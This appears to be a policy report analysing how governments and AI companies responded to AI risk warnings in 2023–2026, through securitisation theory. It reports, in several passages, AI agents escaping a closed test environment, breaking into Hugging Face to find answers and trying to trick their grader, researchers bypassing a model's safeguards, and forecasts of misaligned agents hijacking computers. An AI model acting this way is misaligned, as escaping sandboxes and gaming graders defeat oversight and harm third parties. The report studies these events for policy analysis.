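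In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, argued that Beijing presented AI as a matter of national security to mobilise local governments, companies and researchers. Zeng thought they were receptive because of memories of how China had once suffered from technological weakness. The danger in this account was that China would fall behind. Zeng also thought the policy could backfire, because inward-looking nationalism is bad for AI research. There is little sign of that so far. In mid-2026, American government evaluators judged the best open Chinese models to be between six and eight months behind American ones, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

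### The same date, opposite demands

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the best available. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause. No major company stopped. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

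Neither text gave a date for the catastrophe; the six months in the first was the length of the proposed remedy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the second as a threat-type securitising move for humanity and read it as a call for urgent action, but the sentence contains no deadline and no measure. By the test used here, its signatories named something whose survival was at stake but asked for no more than a high priority. That vagueness probably helps explain why so many people could sign it.

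Biden's executive order followed in October and required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Its use of the Defense Production Act of 1950 was unusual, but the reporting rule was ordinary politics, since regulators make similar demands of drug and aircraft manufacturers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not support a pause in 2023. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so nobody could say how they would use the extra time. This is a fair objection to an early pause, but it does not apply to preparing the means to pause later, which governments could have begun in 2023.

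In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an investment firm, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence might soon follow. *AI 2027* later used almost the same date to argue for slowing down. Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States had to win a race against China, and expected the government to take over the work in a national project. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, but a lead of one or two months would not.

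Whether that reasoning works depends on how racing changes the US lead over China. Suppose the United States is one year ahead and would reach AGI in 2030. A national project brings the date forward to 2027, and China speeds up just as much. The United States still has only one year to spend on safety, and everyone has lost three years of preparation. If the project extends the lead to two years, the United States gains a year for safety work at the end, but everyone still loses the three earlier years. Aschenbrenner could prefer that trade, because researchers may learn much more from the most advanced models than from earlier ones.

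One critic attacked Aschenbrenner's essay using Sears's theory that fear of a rival crowds out protection of humanity. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity", and noted that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in a few words. The most interesting objection was that if AGI by 2027 would cost so much that only a frightened government would pay for it, then frightening the government helps create the short timeline. The critic also doubted that officials who believed survival depended on a lead would ever give up any of it for safety.

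Readers replied that a pause and a treaty both had very little political support, so anyone who rejected a national project had to name an alternative that could happen. Some thought security officials were the only people likely to persuade a Republican administration. Others objected that Sears includes inadequate protection in the definition of failure, which makes it too easy to conclude that national securitisation leads to failure. The critic conceded that the definition was slippery.

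It is reasonable to ask for a feasible alternative to a national project, and a worried government does have other options. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes companies guard their models against Chinese theft. The motive is rivalry, but the same security measures keep the models from terrorists. A government could also limit what models reveal about biological weapons to protect its own citizens, which would benefit other countries too. A race to build the most powerful system has no such shared benefit, and a country that feared losing might even attack its rival's data centres.

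### June 2026: a shutdown without a deadline

Donald Trump repealed Biden's order when he returned to office and promised that government would not hinder the industry. On 2 June 2026 he nevertheless signed his own order on advanced AI, which he had earlier cancelled because he thought it too burdensome (Mowshowitz, *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which companies would give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The framework was voluntary, and Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have made it compulsory without a statute authorizing him to do so.

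Ten days later the Commerce Department used an existing power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the order to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed.

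The government disclosed no specific threat. According to National Law Review, it sent the order as an unpublished letter and printed nothing about the episode in the Federal Register, where American government rules appear. An anonymous White House official called the export controls "a last resort". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American institutions.

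This was the closest any government came that year to taking an exceptional measure over AI. It involved no violence, so it is a borderline case by Floyd's standard, which depends largely on harm. But officials shut down a legal product worldwide within hours, under criteria nobody outside had seen. They made no public securitising move beforehand. They did not say when an attack would come or ask Congress or the public to accept anything. The urgency came from the discovery that a model already in use could do something dangerous.

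The government's quarrel with Anthropic may instead explain the ninety minutes. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. But the quarrel does not explain why OpenAI received similar treatment. Later in June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers that the government had vetted (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

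OpenAI objected to making such access checks permanent, but they lasted. By August the administration had reportedly finished the framework but would not publish it, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes it as voluntary only in name. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which is more sympathetic to Trump, had reached much the same view in June. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expected that the government would have to securitise AI before it could register and control every powerful model. Officials partly achieved this through export law and informal pressure, before any debate about securitising AI had taken place.

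### Asking for the option to slow down

In July OpenAI tested two models, one of them unreleased, on a set of hacking problems. The AI agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers. They also tried to trick the program that graded them. OpenAI had not asked for the break-in, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

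On 28 July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow such work deliberately. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed.

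The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about how soon a slowdown would be necessary. He also notes that the statement leaves the existential danger largely unstated. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but preferred having a plan to panicking.

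By this report's tests, the letter expressed political urgency but was not a securitising move. But its timing makes more sense than that of most warnings, because inspections and agreements take years to prepare.

Members of Congress were preparing more ordinary emergency powers. The Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As in the dispute over Iran, "imminent" could mean either that harm is about to occur or that the last chance to prevent it is near. Under the second meaning, the secretary could act months earlier, on weaker evidence. Another bill introduced in July would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems.

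### September: a ban, a date and a refusal

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. They defined it partly by its ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance, and partly by its ability to dominate people, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The bill therefore presented both humanity and the nation as needing protection. A ban would go well beyond routine regulation, but it would have to pass Congress by the usual votes.

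Five days later an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the decade at 10 per cent. A colleague who stayed, Evan Hubinger, gave a higher figure. OpenAI's policy chief then wrote in an essay that the "policy window is open, for now", as Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026) recounts. The closing window was also a deadline, but for passing a law while the public was paying attention.

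Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company, joint limits among democratic countries and, if possible, an agreement with authoritarian ones.

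The dates in this warning run from 12 March to 12 September 2027. The House of Representatives had one week left before breaking until after the November elections, and bills that had not passed would lapse when a new Congress began on 3 January. That Congress would have about ten weeks before the March date and just over eight months before the September one. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree that needs a whole day to say hello. In September he asked companies to agree voluntary standards while legislators worked.

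Amodei made a strong claim of urgency, but it was at most half a securitising move. He argued that ordinary politics is too slow, which is the usual argument for exceptional powers, but he asked for regulation and for government help with forms of coordination between companies that are legally difficult. He also described economic damage more precisely than he described any threat to survival.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that progress should slow, but Trump disagreed, and on 14 September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Other members of Congress thought Amodei had asked for too little. Ro Khanna wanted a ban on AI that improves itself, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to withdraw its newest model at once unless it could guarantee safety (The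 Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on what he now called "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is not a law, though its text allows that governments may later make these steps law (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). At the signing Trump presented the technology mainly as a contest with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, and he doubted there would be a second place (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

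### The charge of regulatory capture

Some of the most effective opponents questioned the motives behind the warnings more than the forecasts themselves. David Sacks, previously Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "regulatory capture", in which companies obtain rules that protect them from competitors. He accepted that AI might grow beyond human control but thought Anthropic exaggerated how severe and close the danger was, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August he compared federal testing of models to queuing for a driving licence, and said China would win if the United States tried it.

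David Sacks replied "go ahead" to Amodei's September essay. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field, so they could slow down without anybody's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him as saying that if they did not slow down, people would know the campaign was another attempt at capture. It is a good challenge, because a company that slows down alone makes a sacrifice, which is evidence that it means what it says.

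Anthropic partly met it in November by putting off the main training of its next model for at least six weeks. But Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, so a company that waits alone can lose ground quickly, as the employees had warned in July.

Critics also have evidence about who would gain. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that audits and evaluators cost large companies relatively little but could put small ones out of business. It adds that METR, the evaluator behind the estimates of how fast Anthropic is speeding up, receives money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Congress could reduce the problem by having a public body choose and pay the evaluators.

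Malone News compares this to 1906, when the big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection and got taxpayers to fund it. The comparison also supports regulation, since the meat did need inspecting. Rules can favour large companies and still address a real danger. People with no stake in Anthropic, including Sanders and Khanna, want stricter rules than Amodei does.

Trump made a nearly opposite objection, writing that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. He and Sacks cannot both be right about the same rules, but officials could use either argument to reject a warning without examining its predicted date.

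### A speed limit, and the lead over China

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law. The most specific proposal was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build the next one. Amodei again rejected a full pause, because authoritarian states might then build such AI first. Casar answered that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should pass the ban (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

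Amodei's own figures show how rivalry limits the waiting period. He put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If every 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, then

*6 months / 3 months per wait = 2 generations*

would use up the shorter lead, and four generations the longer one. The real delay would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research in the meantime. But the more a wait slows American companies, the more of the lead it uses up, unless China slows down too. Amodei therefore also wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

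Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. A company that fears falling behind, or one that wants rules mainly for its competitors, would choose a short wait for itself and a longer one for everybody. The rise in the share price doesn't show which motive Anthropic had, since investors may have liked the caution or the prospect of protection.

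The same proposal raises Wæver's worry about who gains power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it off. The June shutdown makes his objection harder to dismiss. A published law with a fixed waiting period and a right of appeal would give officials less discretion than they already have.

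### Beijing, Shenzhen and the Senate

The Chinese discussion had also moved beyond the fear of falling behind that Zeng described. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that a runaway increase in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. The essay gave no date for this catastrophe. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

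The essay uses language about humanity, although it comes from China, which Aschenbrenner treated mainly as the rival. But it is only one essay, and earlier that month China's planning agency had promised faster legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, which is closer to riskification than to an emergency. Leaders of a one-party state can also adopt strict measures without visible consent, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether people accept the measures or just obey them.

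Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account said people should always keep AI under control. In September, the two countries had already set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. These steps are useful and show that rivals can talk about a shared danger, but neither government publicly accepted a limit on how powerful its AI may become.

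On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" and demanded immediate action. He said that AI could become smarter than people in the "very near future" and might then escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he cited recent disruption to banks and air travel as a possible beginning of worse breakdowns. This was the clearest securitising move of the year, because he named humanity as the referent object, said time was short and proposed a pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence.

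But a senator's declaration of an emergency has no legal effect. The 1976 law that Trump had used for the Mexican border gives that power to the president, who had called the danger a hoax. Sanders said that 81 per cent of Americans thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI (The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*). That shows wide support for more regulation, but not necessarily for a ban. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January.

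### Who has accepted AI as a threat to survival?

The table applies the three tests to the events of 2026. "Acceptance" means acceptance by an audience that could authorise what the speaker wanted.

| Event | Claim about time | Securitising move | Acceptance | Exceptional measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Access up to 30 days before release | No | Not needed | No |
| Shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Act within hours, no date of harm | None in public | Only within the executive | Borderline, for 19 days |
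| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Automated research may be close | No | Company support, no government commitment | No |
| Superintelligence ban bill | Act before such AI exists | Yes, for humanity and the nation | No | None adopted |
| Amodei's two essays | Great damage possible in 6 to 12 months | Partly | Other company heads agreed, Trump did not | No |
| *Qiushi* essay | First signs already visible | Partly, for humanity | Unclear | None known |
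| Trump–Xi talks | None stated | No | Agreement in general terms | No |
| Sanders's speech | "Very near future" | Yes, for humanity | Not by 5 December | No |

No government has securitised catastrophic AI failure on behalf of humanity. Sanders and the 2023 letters argued for it, and many people who build AI seem to believe their warnings, but company employees cannot give a government new powers. American security officials have partly securitised the narrower danger to the nation that foreigners or criminals might use a powerful model for cyberattacks, though the evidence for this is what officials did rather than any public argument. The possibility that a model might escape everybody's control has so far led to ordinary bills and voluntary promises.

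### Dates, demonstrations or rivalry

Dates alone explain little of this. A pause campaign in 2023 did not stop any company, and Amodei's much nearer date in 2026 has so far led to a non-binding accord. The most drastic measure came in June, when officials gave no date.

Demonstrated capabilities better explain when people acted. The shutdown followed a report that researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards. Bills were already in preparation before the break-in at Hugging Face, but more followed, and Amodei cited the incident as one of two reasons for changing his position. After such failures, LawAI, a legal research group, said the issues had moved "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". A demonstration also gives forecasters a starting point. Amodei estimated that a group of agents like OpenAI's would take 6 to 12 months to become much more dangerous.

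Rivalry with China explains how officials acted and why they did not go further. They used export controls, which treat foreign users as the danger, and the main argument against binding rules was that China would win. This fits Sears's theory well. But rivalry was just as strong in early 2025, when the administration was removing restrictions, so it cannot explain why officials began adding them in June 2026. Rivalry also gave people reasons both for and against restrictions that month, since opponents of the shutdown warned that it would help Chinese companies sell their own models.

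These conclusions rest on a handful of events under two very different presidents, and capability, forecasts and public alarm all rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The next Congress will provide a better test, because Amodei's warning covers most of its first nine months. If members pass binding limits that spring without another break-in, there will be stronger evidence than there is now that an approaching date can prompt action. If they act only after another break-in, the break-in will be the better explanation. An exemption for any work that might help the United States stay ahead of China would mean that the limits still depend on rivalry between the two countries.
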